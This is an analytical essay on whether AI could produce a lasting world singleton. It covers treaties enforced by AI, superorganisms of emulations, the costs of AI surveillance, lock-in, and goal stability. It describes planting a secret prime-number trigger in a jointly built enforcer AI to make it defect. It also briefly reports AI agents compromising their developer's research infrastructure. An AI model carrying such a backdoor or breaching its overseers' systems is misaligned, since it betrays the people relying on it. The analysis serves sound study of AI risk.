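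*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such a deal exists under very broad conditions. The range of acceptable deals is wider if both sides dislike risk. Suppose each side values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. A would then accept as little as 28.8 guaranteed units instead of war, and B as little as 12.8.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that the prospect of far greater resources can weaken the incentive to fight, even though a larger share for one side still means a smaller one for the other. Suppose AI raised the total to 10,000 units, with 6,000 going to A and 4,000 to B. If 1,000 were enough to satisfy A almost completely, A would have little reason to risk its share to take B's. This doesn't work for a power with linear values, such as one that wants as many galaxies as possible, because multiplying everything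 by 100 leaves war as attractive as before.

Differences in values can also make a deal more attractive. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, racing animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, to control the first AGI. If each side has an even chance of winning, and winning is worth 100, each can expect 50. But they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many insects. Tomasik guesses that this might be worth 60 to each side.

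### Why a growing power would break the deal

Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

Suppose A and B agree to split 100 units 60 to 40, but A is growing and will soon have a 90% chance of winning a war. A could then expect 72 units from fighting, so it would break the deal and demand at least that much, leaving B with at most 28. B can expect 32 from fighting today, so it attacks now, even though both sides would have preferred the original split. A could offer B more in advance, but A could take that back too once it was stronger.

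*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's problems, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before advanced AI arrives. AI might raise one side's odds of winning from 60% to 90% within months, which would leave its rival little time to do anything except attack or give in.

AI might also solve the problem. *AGI and Lock-in* speculates that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise, and arm those systems well enough to enforce it. Each side would then need to trust the jointly built systems rather than the other side's promises.

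In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how two countries could merge into a singleton by treaty. They would align an AGI with the treaty's text, store copies of the AGI in several places, and make their military and police AIs obey the treaty and refer unclear cases to the AGI. They could also reload the original AGI to check its successors, which he compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. He thinks both countries would probably want some treaties of this kind, because the treaties would avoid the losses from war or economic conflict.

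The enforcers would have to stay stronger than A however much A grew, or stop A from arming. Otherwise A could break the treaty as soon as it outgrew them, and B would have the same reason to attack now. MacAskill notes that such treaties needn't last indefinitely, but an expiry date would bring back much of the danger. If A had kept growing, B could face a 90% chance of defeat when the treaty expired, so the weaker side has good reason to insist on a permanent treaty.

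Leaders might want a singleton for selfish reasons. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that AI could speed up the technological and social changes that cause wars and shifts of power. If upheavals that used to come every 50 years came every five, a ruler who wanted only to survive and stay in office might need a much more stable world than today's. The paper's examples of what this might require include central enforcement of international agreements. Once leaders had set up such enforcement, making it last much longer might take little extra effort.

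### What each side would have to verify

Both sides would need to know that the enforcers' real goal was to uphold the treaty. They could test this by running copies of the enforcers through thousands of simulated crises, including some that offered a chance to favour one side. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers at least as capable as the system they are testing should be able to spot any flaw in a simulation that would reveal the test to that system.

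But some inputs are easy for a system to recognise and almost impossible for testers to produce. The paper's example is the factors of a very large number. In a joint project, an engineer from A could choose two huge prime numbers and secretly train the enforcer to change sides when it saw them. B's testers would know at most the product, and could run simulations for years without triggering the change.

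To find such a trap, B would need tools for reading the enforcer's internal workings. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually develop very transparent AGI. But they have in mind an institution that can take its time and ban competing systems. Rivals in an AI race might have only months, and each would have to worry about sabotage by the other.

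The two sides would also have to check that nobody had other armed systems. MacAskill's condition covers all military and law-enforcement AIs and robots in both countries, because even a perfectly loyal enforcer would be no use against a larger secret army. The faster someone could build such an army, the better the inspections must be. Suppose A has 60 units under the treaty, would have 100 if it secretly built an army, and would keep only 20 if inspectors caught it. A gains on average by cheating if its chance of escaping detection is above 50%. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the project in any given year, A would escape 12.5% of the time if the army takes three years to build and 71% of the time if it takes six months, so it would gain by cheating only in the second case.

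AI treaties face a serious problem because civilian equipment might become military very quickly. A data centre that designs medicines could be planning an invasion the next day, and factory robots could start building weapons. Stronger enforcers would help, because a small arsenal that inspectors missed would then be less dangerous. But the countries would be giving the enforcers more power in return for less intrusive inspections.

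### Bostrom's routes from many powers to one

In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers how a singleton might form in a world that already has several superintelligent systems. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the book's eleventh chapter, describes a "second transition", another technological leap large enough to give one of the systems a decisive strategic advantage.

The two leaps might involve different kinds of machine intelligence. In the comments on *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group post about the chapter, one reader suggested that emulations (software that reproduces particular human brains) could come first and create a highly multipolar world. Research on AI designed from scratch would continue, so the world might not stay multipolar for long. Another reader thought population growth and redistribution might leave nobody with enough spare capital to pay for that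 research.

If each leap had an independent 20% chance of producing a singleton, the chance would be 36% after two leaps and 67% after five. Powers that can't tell who will win the next leap therefore have a reason to unite before it happens. By uniting, three equal powers could each secure a third of the world instead of a one-in-three chance of ruling all of it. A power that expected to win would be much harder to persuade.

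Bostrom's "unification by treaty" would prevent wars and a race to colonize space, and it would let the members test new forms of machine intelligence thoroughly before anyone used them. It could also protect emulations and other digital minds from exploitation and guarantee a standard of living, though that guarantee would require some control of population. The main difficulty, according to the summary, is compliance.

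### Shulman's superorganisms

Bostrom's chapter also discusses superorganisms. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines them as groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, run a copy for an hour, then delete that copy and start a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output on short tasks several times. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would consent to being deleted.

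Some people might already be willing to be deleted if copies of them survived. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Others might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. In a competitive market, wages would fall to the cost of running an emulation, so even a small advantage in productivity could let superorganisms drive out everyone else.

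Superorganisms could make war more likely. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could replace the copies it lost. If its population doubled every three weeks, it would recover in about ten weeks. In the bargaining example, war would then destroy little that the superorganism cared about, so there would be fewer deals that it preferred to fighting.

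The same loyalty could make treaties easier to enforce. Two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, could send joint inspection teams everywhere. Every team would include copies from both sides, running inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and any member could raise the alarm independently. Messages would be short and public to prevent hidden codes, and the teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state to erase any military secrets they had learned. Shulman thinks that if enough superorganisms joined such a system, it could produce a global singleton.

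His inspectors avoid one of the hardest problems with a jointly designed enforcer, because neither side has to understand the other's copies. Each can rely on its own to report cheating. But detecting a breach doesn't stop it. If there are only two members and B's inspectors report that A is preparing for war, B still needs enough force to stop A.

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, describes Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. The argument doesn't depend entirely on emulations, because copies of an AI model could play the same part if their values were stable and they didn't mind being deleted. Millidge (2026) speculates that AIs might even merge into a "supermind", because they can communicate and coordinate much more easily than people, whose brains are physically separate. Like economies of scale, such a merger depends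 on coordination becoming easy enough.

### When does a treaty become a singleton?

Most treaties clearly don't create a singleton. If inspectors can only report a breach, the members still have to decide whether to punish it, and a strong member can defy them. It is harder to say whether a treaty creates a singleton if its enforcers could defeat any member, especially if their only job is something like preventing the use of weapons that could destroy civilization. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that many groups might agree to a permanent ban on such weapons.

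In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant described a kind of global monopolies commission. Another replied that it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since it could overcome any local challenge to its authority, and the first agreed. But Bostrom also requires effective control over major features of the singleton's domain, such as taxation and territory. A weapons ban might leave those to its members. The test on the EA Forum is even harder to pass because it requires a singleton to behave like one coherent agent. Countries that gave up their worst weapons but quarrelled about everything else would hardly do that.

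For stability, the enforcers' strength seems to matter more than how many duties they have. A force that could defeat every country could also take over taxation, and only its own goals would prevent this. If the members of the agreement could jointly rewrite those goals, they would together be the highest authority, much like the voters of a world republic. But if any member could leave and rearm, the world would still be multipolar.

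Some writers define "singleton" much more narrowly. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) uses it to mean one ultimate AGI that controls everything.

| Arrangement | Singleton for Bostrom? | Singleton for Millidge? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors report breaches and members decide what to do | No | No |
| AI enforcers can defeat any member but only ban weapons | Probably | No |
| AI enforcers can defeat any member and also control taxes and borders | Yes | Probably not |
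| One AGI controls everything | Yes | Yes |

How people define a singleton can greatly change the odds they give it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* sorts stable outcomes into unipolar, multipolar and catastrophic. Suppose a forecaster assigns them probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If there is no catastrophe, a singleton then has a 40% chance. But some multipolar outcomes might be treaties enforced by AI. If such treaties made up half the multipolar probability and counted as singletons, the chance would rise to 70%, even though the forecaster still expected the same events.

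This may explain part of the disagreement between Bostrom, who thinks a singleton more likely than not, and Millidge, who thinks a multipolar outcome more probable. Millidge's reasons include diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware and narrow gaps between competitors. These make it less likely that one AI will pull far ahead of the rest, but they give little reason to doubt that rivals could merge by agreement. Closely matched powers may even find it easier to agree, since none can expect to win alone.

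### What could stop rivals from uniting?

When both parties would accept a range of deals, they can disagree about which to choose. A would like 68 units and B would like A to have 48, and each may hold out or threaten to wreck the talks, hoping the other will give way. Tomasik suggests dividing according to each side's chance of winning, but a side that expects to grow will want a share based on its future strength. He compares such a side to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that.

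Some disputes are over things that seem impossible to divide, such as control of a holy city. Fearon considers this a weaker explanation for war, because countries can usually trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. A lottery with the same 60-to-40 odds as the war would destroy nothing, so A's expected share would be 60 units and B's would be 40. It could even satisfy the unusual agent who prefers gambles to equal shares, if something forced the loser to accept the result. However, Tomasik reports that people offered money to give up a sacred value often become less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value in return.

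Hidden capabilities can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose A believes it has a 75% chance of winning, because of a secret model, and B believes it has a 60% chance. A wants at least 60 units and B wants at least 48, which adds up to 108. A could reveal the model to prove its strength, but B might then find a defence against it. Inspectors like Shulman's could perhaps examine both sides' secrets, report only the odds, and forget the rest. But both sides would need to trust the inspectors before agreeing on anything else.

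Disarming is also dangerous, because a side that hands over its weapons first could lose everything. The parties could reduce this risk by disarming in stages. If A has a strength of 60 and B has 40, they could each agree to hand the enforcers a tenth of their weapons at a time. If A cheated in the first round, it would still have 60 and B would have 36. Cheating would improve A's position only slightly, and B would stop disarming before the next round.

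Domestic opposition might block even a deal that was good for both countries. Suppose A's ruler personally controls half of the country's wealth and would control only a tenth under the union. The ruler would expect 24 units from war and 6 from a peaceful division, so might choose war even though the country as a whole would expect 12 fewer units from it. Generals would also lose their commands, and voters might refuse to let foreigners help write the rules for an army stronger than their own. The US Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations, although President Wilson had been the League's leading advocate. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it expected the Western countries to outvote it.

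The United States and China held talks on AI in late 2026, but a treaty enforced by AI would go far beyond anything they have agreed to.

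## Could cheap surveillance and AI enforcement prevent every revolt?

A singleton created by conquest or treaty would still have to keep its power, which no government has yet done indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses four reasons governments have fallen: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies and ideas, and rebellion. A worldwide regime served by loyal AI might escape most of these.

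### Why regimes have fallen

Military coups have usually threatened dictators more than popular revolts have. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s. By the decade up to 2012, that share had fallen below 10%, while the share who lost office amid revolts had tripled since the end of the Cold War, from 4% to 12%.

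But a revolt's success also depends on whether soldiers obey orders. Non-violent movements have better odds partly because they make security forces more likely to disobey or change sides. During the Arab Spring, the relatively professional armies of Egypt and Tunisia resisted calls for a brutal crackdown, and both presidents fell. In Syria, the largely clan-based security services defended the regime, which lasted until its army collapsed in 2024.

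A regime often survives the fall of its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that using changes of leader to measure changes of regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50%.

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main problem for totalitarian regimes. In *What the Future Holds*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he asks whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat, but the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died. To outlast its founder, a regime needs successors who still believe in it. Caplan thinks a totalitarian state with freer neighbours falls dangerously far behind if it isolates its future leaders, but risks their losing faith if it lets them see the outside world. He thinks Soviet party members lost faith because they could see that people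 elsewhere were richer and happier.

Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government, which would remove the neighbours. In another post on Bet On It, he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admits that the estimate involves guesswork, and he made it long before today's AI. A lasting singleton of some kind should be more likely, since a singleton need not be totalitarian.

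Anders Sandberg found, in an analysis cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which seems to conflict with Caplan's view. But most dictators lose power before they grow old, whereas Stalin and Mao survived every other threat and died in office. Suppose a ruler faces a yearly risk of 6% from rebellion, 2% from ageing, 1.9% from foreign intervention and 0.1% from everything else.

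| Risks removed | Remaining yearly risk | Average time in power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10 years |
| Ageing | 8% | 12.5 years |
| Rebellion | 4% | 25 years |
| Rebellion and foreign intervention | 2.1% | 48 years |
| Rebellion, foreign intervention and ageing | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

Ending ageing adds only two and a half years to the ruler's time in power while the other risks remain, but about 950 years if ageing is the last major risk left. Loyal soldiers, longer lives and the absence of rivals could therefore prolong a ruler's time in power far more together than any of them could alone.

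### What loyal AI would change

Even without AI, a singleton would have no foreign invaders and no richer neighbours to unsettle its officials. AI would matter more for succession and rebellion. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, so that the regime would never have needed a successor.

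If loyal AI systems also ran the army, the power stations and the farms, neither a mutiny nor a general strike could hurt the government. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites an argument that factory employment helped democracy by making mass mobilization more likely and harder to suppress. Loyal AI would reverse that trend. People could still take up arms, but they would have no realistic chance against a large enough force of loyal machines.

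New technologies and ideas are harder to rule out. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if one coalition is already dominant and has as many loyal AI agents as it wants, an invention is unlikely to favour a powerless group's values so strongly that the group could defeat the coalition. This argument is convincing about force but less so about persuasion. Protestantism also spread by converting princes, who already had armies. A human ruler could likewise adopt a new ideology, and loyal AI would then carry out the new orders. The singleton would survive, but its new values might horrify its founders.

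A regime might not need to watch its subjects, because a dictator could fill the world with subjects who sincerely approve of the dictatorship. MacAskill points out that most future beings will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too.

### Weapons, escape and ideas

Without such subjects, a dominant institution would have to prevent some things by force. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it would need to control military capabilities, stop people from escaping its reach, and possibly limit the spread of some ideas.

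Rebels could try to build enough defences to hold out, or enough destructive power to bring the institution down. Defences against a vastly stronger army would be large and easy to notice. Destroying the institution would take a worldwide attack, because the institution could keep copies of everything important in many places. A small laboratory making a virus is much harder to find than a tank factory, so preventing such attacks might require extensive surveillance. But any civilization that wanted to survive would have to deal with such weapons, so keeping one ruler in power would not be the only reason for this surveillance.

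Bans on weapons can work for a long time if there are no outsiders. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, and rearmed only after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton would face no outside fleet unless some of its own people left and built one. It would therefore need to stop unauthorized space travel, at least until it had claimed everything within reach. Controlling its own distant colonies would be a separate problem.

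A government with loyal AI might be able to let its subjects publish whatever they liked, because it wouldn't depend on human officers who could be swayed by what they read. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for exceptions. Some arguments might change the AI systems' own goals. The government might also rely on AI that was stable but not the best available, and would then have to stop anyone from developing something better.

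A singleton that can prevent every revolution might still let its people vote. If the AI enforcers were loyal to a constitution rather than a person, they could remove a president who lost an election and refused to leave.

### The cost of watching everyone

The most extreme system that *AGI and Lock-in* considers, short of replacing the population, assigns one loyal AI to watch each person constantly. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, one watcher would have cost $87,600 a year, and eight billion would have cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's output. The world also had only enough chips for a few million watchers.

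If the price fell a thousandfold, the bill would be $0.7 trillion, less than governments spend on their armed forces. The price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and at those rates a thousandfold fall would take between 12 and 39 years.

The price of using AI has fallen faster than that. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), estimates that having AI watch all 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, or $315 per camera. This assumes that a model looks at one frame every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. At that price, watching one video feed for each of eight billion people would cost $2.5 trillion a year, about 280 times less than the 2022 figure. Patel says that a given level of AI capability gets ten times cheaper every year. If so,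 the annual cost would fall to $25 billion after two more years.

But these watchers would be much worse than the ones in the first calculation. A cheap model that sees one still picture every ten seconds would miss whispered conversations and might not recognize a clever plot. Using a better model, at $5 per million tokens, would cost $126 trillion, or about the whole world's output. A government could instead use the cheap model for everyone and send only the most suspicious 1% of the footage to the better one, for a total of about $3.8 trillion.

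Computing prices might not keep falling, either. In an interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed how they will rise if the big AI companies outbid everyone else. A government that tried to buy trillions of dollars' worth of computing power would also push prices up. A singleton could take the chips instead, but then it couldn't use them for anything else.

Watching dangerous places would be much cheaper than watching everyone. At Dwarkesh Patel's price, analysing footage from 100 cameras at each of a million laboratories, chip factories, data centres and launch sites would cost about $30 billion a year. Much of the equipment already exists. China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), and analysing all their footage in the same way would cost about $190 billion a year.

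Governments also have a lot of information that nobody has had time to read. The US Treasury's financial-crime office receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If each report is 2,000 tokens long, a cheap model could read them all for $800. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a comprehensive picture of someone's life. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) explains that AI can also answer plain-language questions about video footage. An official could ask who had visited a certain house instead of watching months of recordings.

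If plotters are rare, even a very accurate surveillance system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is plotting against the government and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In a world of 8 billion people, it would flag 8 million innocent people and at most 8,000 plotters. A free country couldn't arrest them all, but a singleton could have AI investigate each of them. At $1,000 each, the investigations would cost only $8 billion, though a ruthless ruler might skip them and arrest everyone flagged.

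### The narrow corridor

A government that finds rebels must also act to stop them. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used AI to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the department responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the findings. AI officials might fix such problems, but the government would have to let them enforce the rules as well as monitor people.

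Bullock and colleagues use a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of state. A "despotic Leviathan" is so strong that it suppresses society, and an "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect rights. Technology can push a country out of the corridor on either side.

AI could push a country towards despotism by making monitoring so cheap that the state can punish every minor offence. Existing laws are often written on the assumption that officials will overlook some violations. For example, drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and Tesla's self-driving software learned to do the same. American regulators had Tesla change the software in 2022, but few people would accept equally strict enforcement for human drivers. Schneier on Security expects automated enforcement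 to deter people from challenging existing rules, which would slow social progress. That deterrence might help a ruler, because a movement that never breaks a small rule is unlikely to grow into a revolt.

The same technology could help people hide. AI might design false identities or financial arrangements too complicated for investigators to follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any government could check. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". Earlier digital technologies also helped both sides. Electronic payments made much of the economy visible to governments, while cryptocurrencies gave criminals new ways to launder money. Social media made it easier for people to organize protests and for dictators to track opponents.

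This arms race is a good reason to doubt that AI will help every government to control its territory, let alone the world. People who already live under a dominant institution have less reason for hope, because the institution would have far more AI than they did and could ban the kinds that were best at hiding things. A ban would have serious drawbacks, but so would allowing private AI. If each private agent needed a watcher that used as much computing power as it did, half of the computing power would go on surveillance. A country that diverted that much would probably fall behind its rivals, but a singleton might be able to do it.

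### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start, since it could use each period of stability to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government use 10 fairly safe years to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on.

Suppose the chance of losing power is 5% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance of never losing power is then

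(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0125) × …

which is about 90%. Most of the danger comes early, and a regime that survives the first two periods has a 97.5% chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 5% instead, the chance of survival is 60% after ten periods, 0.6% after 100, and eventually close to zero. A constant 5% per decade would be close to the historical rate for large empires.

Longer periods would help a regime last much longer, even if the risk in each period didn't fall. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the last, so 17 of them cover about 1.3 million years. With a 5% risk in every period, the regime would have a 42% chance of lasting that long.

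The process could start with modest aims. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring new dangers, such as widely available biological weapons, and surveillance would reduce these dangers and also help the people in power stay there. Caplan warns on Bet On It that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian. Well-founded fears could have the same result. Citizens might accept ten years of surveillance to stop a plague, then find that they could no longer vote to end the surveillance.

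### Who controls the loyal AI?

The argument depends most on loyal AI. Whether an AI system's goals would stay fixed for thousands of years is a separate question, but even perfect loyalty would leave open whom the AI should obey. A general who plans a coup today has to persuade many officers, any of whom might report him, but if an AI army obeyed whoever held the right password, a single traitor who obtained it could take over within hours.

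Suppose five administrators each have an independent 1% chance of turning traitor in a given year. If any one of them can command the army, the yearly risk of a coup is 4.9%. If three must agree, it falls to about 0.001%. The real risks wouldn't be independent, because one conspirator could recruit the others. Requiring more administrators to agree also makes it easier for a few of them to paralyse the government by refusing. A successful coup of this kind would replace the ruler, but the singleton could easily survive.

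Companies that supply AI can currently refuse orders somewhat as soldiers can, but a singleton that owned its models wouldn't need their consent. Anthropic declined to include mass domestic surveillance in its contracts with the US Department of War, arguing that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. But a government can look for another supplier. According to Axios, OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon doesn't explicitly prohibit the government from using data it buys without a warrant on Americans' movements and web browsing.

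### One attack on a centralized system

*AGI and Lock-in* identifies cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about controlling weapons. A worldwide system might be vulnerable to a hack that would do only local damage in a divided world. Suppose a singleton has five security systems, any one of which could keep order alone, and each has a 10% chance per century of being disabled by an attack. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same century is 0.001%. If all five run the same software, so that one attack disables them all, the chance is 10%.

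Using copies of one AI would therefore both help and endanger a ruler. An input that corrupts one copy would probably corrupt them all, whereas human soldiers vary, so a message that persuades one to desert leaves others unmoved. The ruler could use several different designs, but each would need its own testing, and they might interpret the same order differently.

If the attacker gained control of the system, the world would have a new ruler but still be a singleton. If the system only shut down, loyal staff could restore it from backups, and people with no weapons or factories might not be able to build a rival power in a week without police. A shutdown would be much more dangerous if regional governors had their own robots and were waiting for a chance to secede.

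### Threats that nobody foresees

The best-known natural disasters would probably not destroy a well-prepared AI regime. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. The most dangerous asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the sky with dust, and AI could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. But some threats might be unavoidable. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) points out that no agency could prevent the end of the universe.

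Unknown threats are a bigger problem for lock-in escape velocity, because a ruler can't deliberately reduce a risk that nobody has thought of. Suppose the total risk falls quickly at first but never drops below 0.01% per decade. The regime would have an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

A long record of safety wouldn't show that the risk had become tiny. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts the chance of a first failure in the next period at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* safe periods. By this rule, a regime that had lasted 1,000 years, or 100 decades, would still have about a 1% chance of failing in the next decade. To justify a much lower estimate, its rulers would need to understand what could destroy it.

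Surprises might become rarer over time. MacAskill expects disruptive inventions to slow as civilization approaches technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered nearly everything it could. A ruler could also ban research, at the risk of becoming less competent. But for a 50% chance of lasting a million years, a singleton would need a risk of collapse nearly 8,000 times lower than that of the empires in Taagepera's data.

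## Could a singleton keep its goals from changing?

A singleton could keep power for a million years but end up using it for something its founders would have hated. To prevent this, the founders would have to store their goals without errors, build AI systems that pursue those goals, and make sure the systems still pursue them after learning new things. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and his co-authors call their argument about storage solid but are somewhat less certain about the other two tasks.

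### Storing a goal

Written instructions leave a lot out. We can still read the Bible, for example, but its authors didn't record enough for us to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas created by later technology. With AGI, founders could instead store a whole mind that later generations could question, such as an emulation of a founder's brain or an AI that had discussed borderline cases with the founders at length.

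In a computer, such a mind is a very long string of ones and zeros, or bits, and hardware faults occasionally flip one. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

With five copies, at least three have to be wrong to cause an error, and the chance of that falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies makes an error roughly 30 times less likely.

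Real hardware is far more reliable than this. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, and every night the computer resets each bit to the majority value of its copies. Over a billion years, a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) would pick up almost a million errors with three copies. With five copies, the chance of even one error would be about 0.003%.

The nightly repair is essential because information stored during a computation decays unless the machine actively maintains it (Gács 1986). A hard drive sealed in a vault would also eventually lose its data, however many copies it held.

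AI systems must also calculate without letting errors build up. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to do this by repeating each step on several pieces of hardware and passing the most common result to the next step. A calculation of *w* steps then needs about *w* log *w* operations, so going from a billion steps to a billion billion only doubles the number of repetitions per step.

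Many calculations need even less redundancy. Pippenger (1985) showed in *On Networks of Noisy Gates* that for "almost all" functions, in a certain sense, unreliable components can replace perfect ones if their number is increased by a constant factor. But Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* that some functions do need the logarithmic factor, such as checking whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

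All these methods assume that errors are roughly independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so a singleton would also need copies in many places.

### Building agents that pursue it

Even if a singleton stored its goals perfectly, it would still need something to act on them. In 2026, AI systems usually do what their developers want, but not reliably enough to be trusted with control of an army. Developers still catch them breaking rules, as when OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure.

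However, a singleton would have an easier problem than today's AI companies. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that human-level AI would be enough to keep its goals stable, so nobody would need to align a superintelligence. Because a dominant institution could ban competing systems, it could also use slow and expensive methods, such as spending years studying how one AI works.

The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, either. If each human generation passed on 99% of its goals to the next, less than 90% of the original goals would remain after 11 generations. An AI that captured only 90% of them at the start, but never had to hand over power again, would preserve more of them from then on.

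Filling a singleton's government with copies of its founder, as in MacAskill's story about Stalin, probably wouldn't be a stable way to preserve the founder's goals. People's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge.

Finnveden and his co-authors think that if nobody solves alignment, the most likely result is a world run by misaligned AI. That world could also be a singleton, though not one the AI's builders wanted.

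### Keeping the goal while learning

People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure, and new arguments. An AI needn't get hungry or old, but it has to keep learning if it is to govern a changing world.

If an AI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never touched, it could keep them from changing by storing the file safely. Human values seem instead to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so a new experience can shift them. Present AI systems look more like people in this respect, since training adjusts billions of numbers together and nobody can identify which ones encode the goals.

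The simplest remedy that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes is to reset AI systems often to a thoroughly tested state. Suppose each system has a 1% chance per year of drifting. After a century without resets, 63% would have drifted. With monthly resets, only about 0.04% would have drifted at any given time, and the rest could outvote or overpower them.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky describes a more extreme version, in which people exist as software in a virtual world that resets itself whenever anything important changes. He thinks such methods could keep a society stable for billions of years, but finds the prospect scary and is "far from confident" in his reasoning.

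Resets also erase whatever the system has learned since the last one, which is fine for a guard but not for a researcher who needs years to understand a problem. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes letting such researchers keep their memories but requiring copies that have spent much less time on the problem to approve each new idea. These copies might not understand every decision, but they could stop a catastrophic one. Other monitors could watch for changes in the researcher's goals without reading the argument that caused them, so the same argument couldn't corrupt the monitors.

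For important decisions, the institution could start up a preserved original, which would have had no chance to drift. Someone would have to tell it what had happened since its creation, which could take a long time after 10,000 years, and whoever chose the facts could influence its answer. The institution could therefore start several originals, inform each one differently, let some advise on how to inform the others, and have them all discuss the decision. It could also take a majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds, which would remove drift that was effectively random.

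### When every copy makes the same mistake

A vote among copies can't remove an error that they all share. Each copy errs 1% of the time in every column of the table below, but in the last column a tenth of those errors come from a flaw that affects every copy at once.

| Copies | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if a tenth of errors are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
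| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 101 | practically zero | 0.10% |

With shared errors, the risk never falls below 0.1%, no matter how many copies vote.

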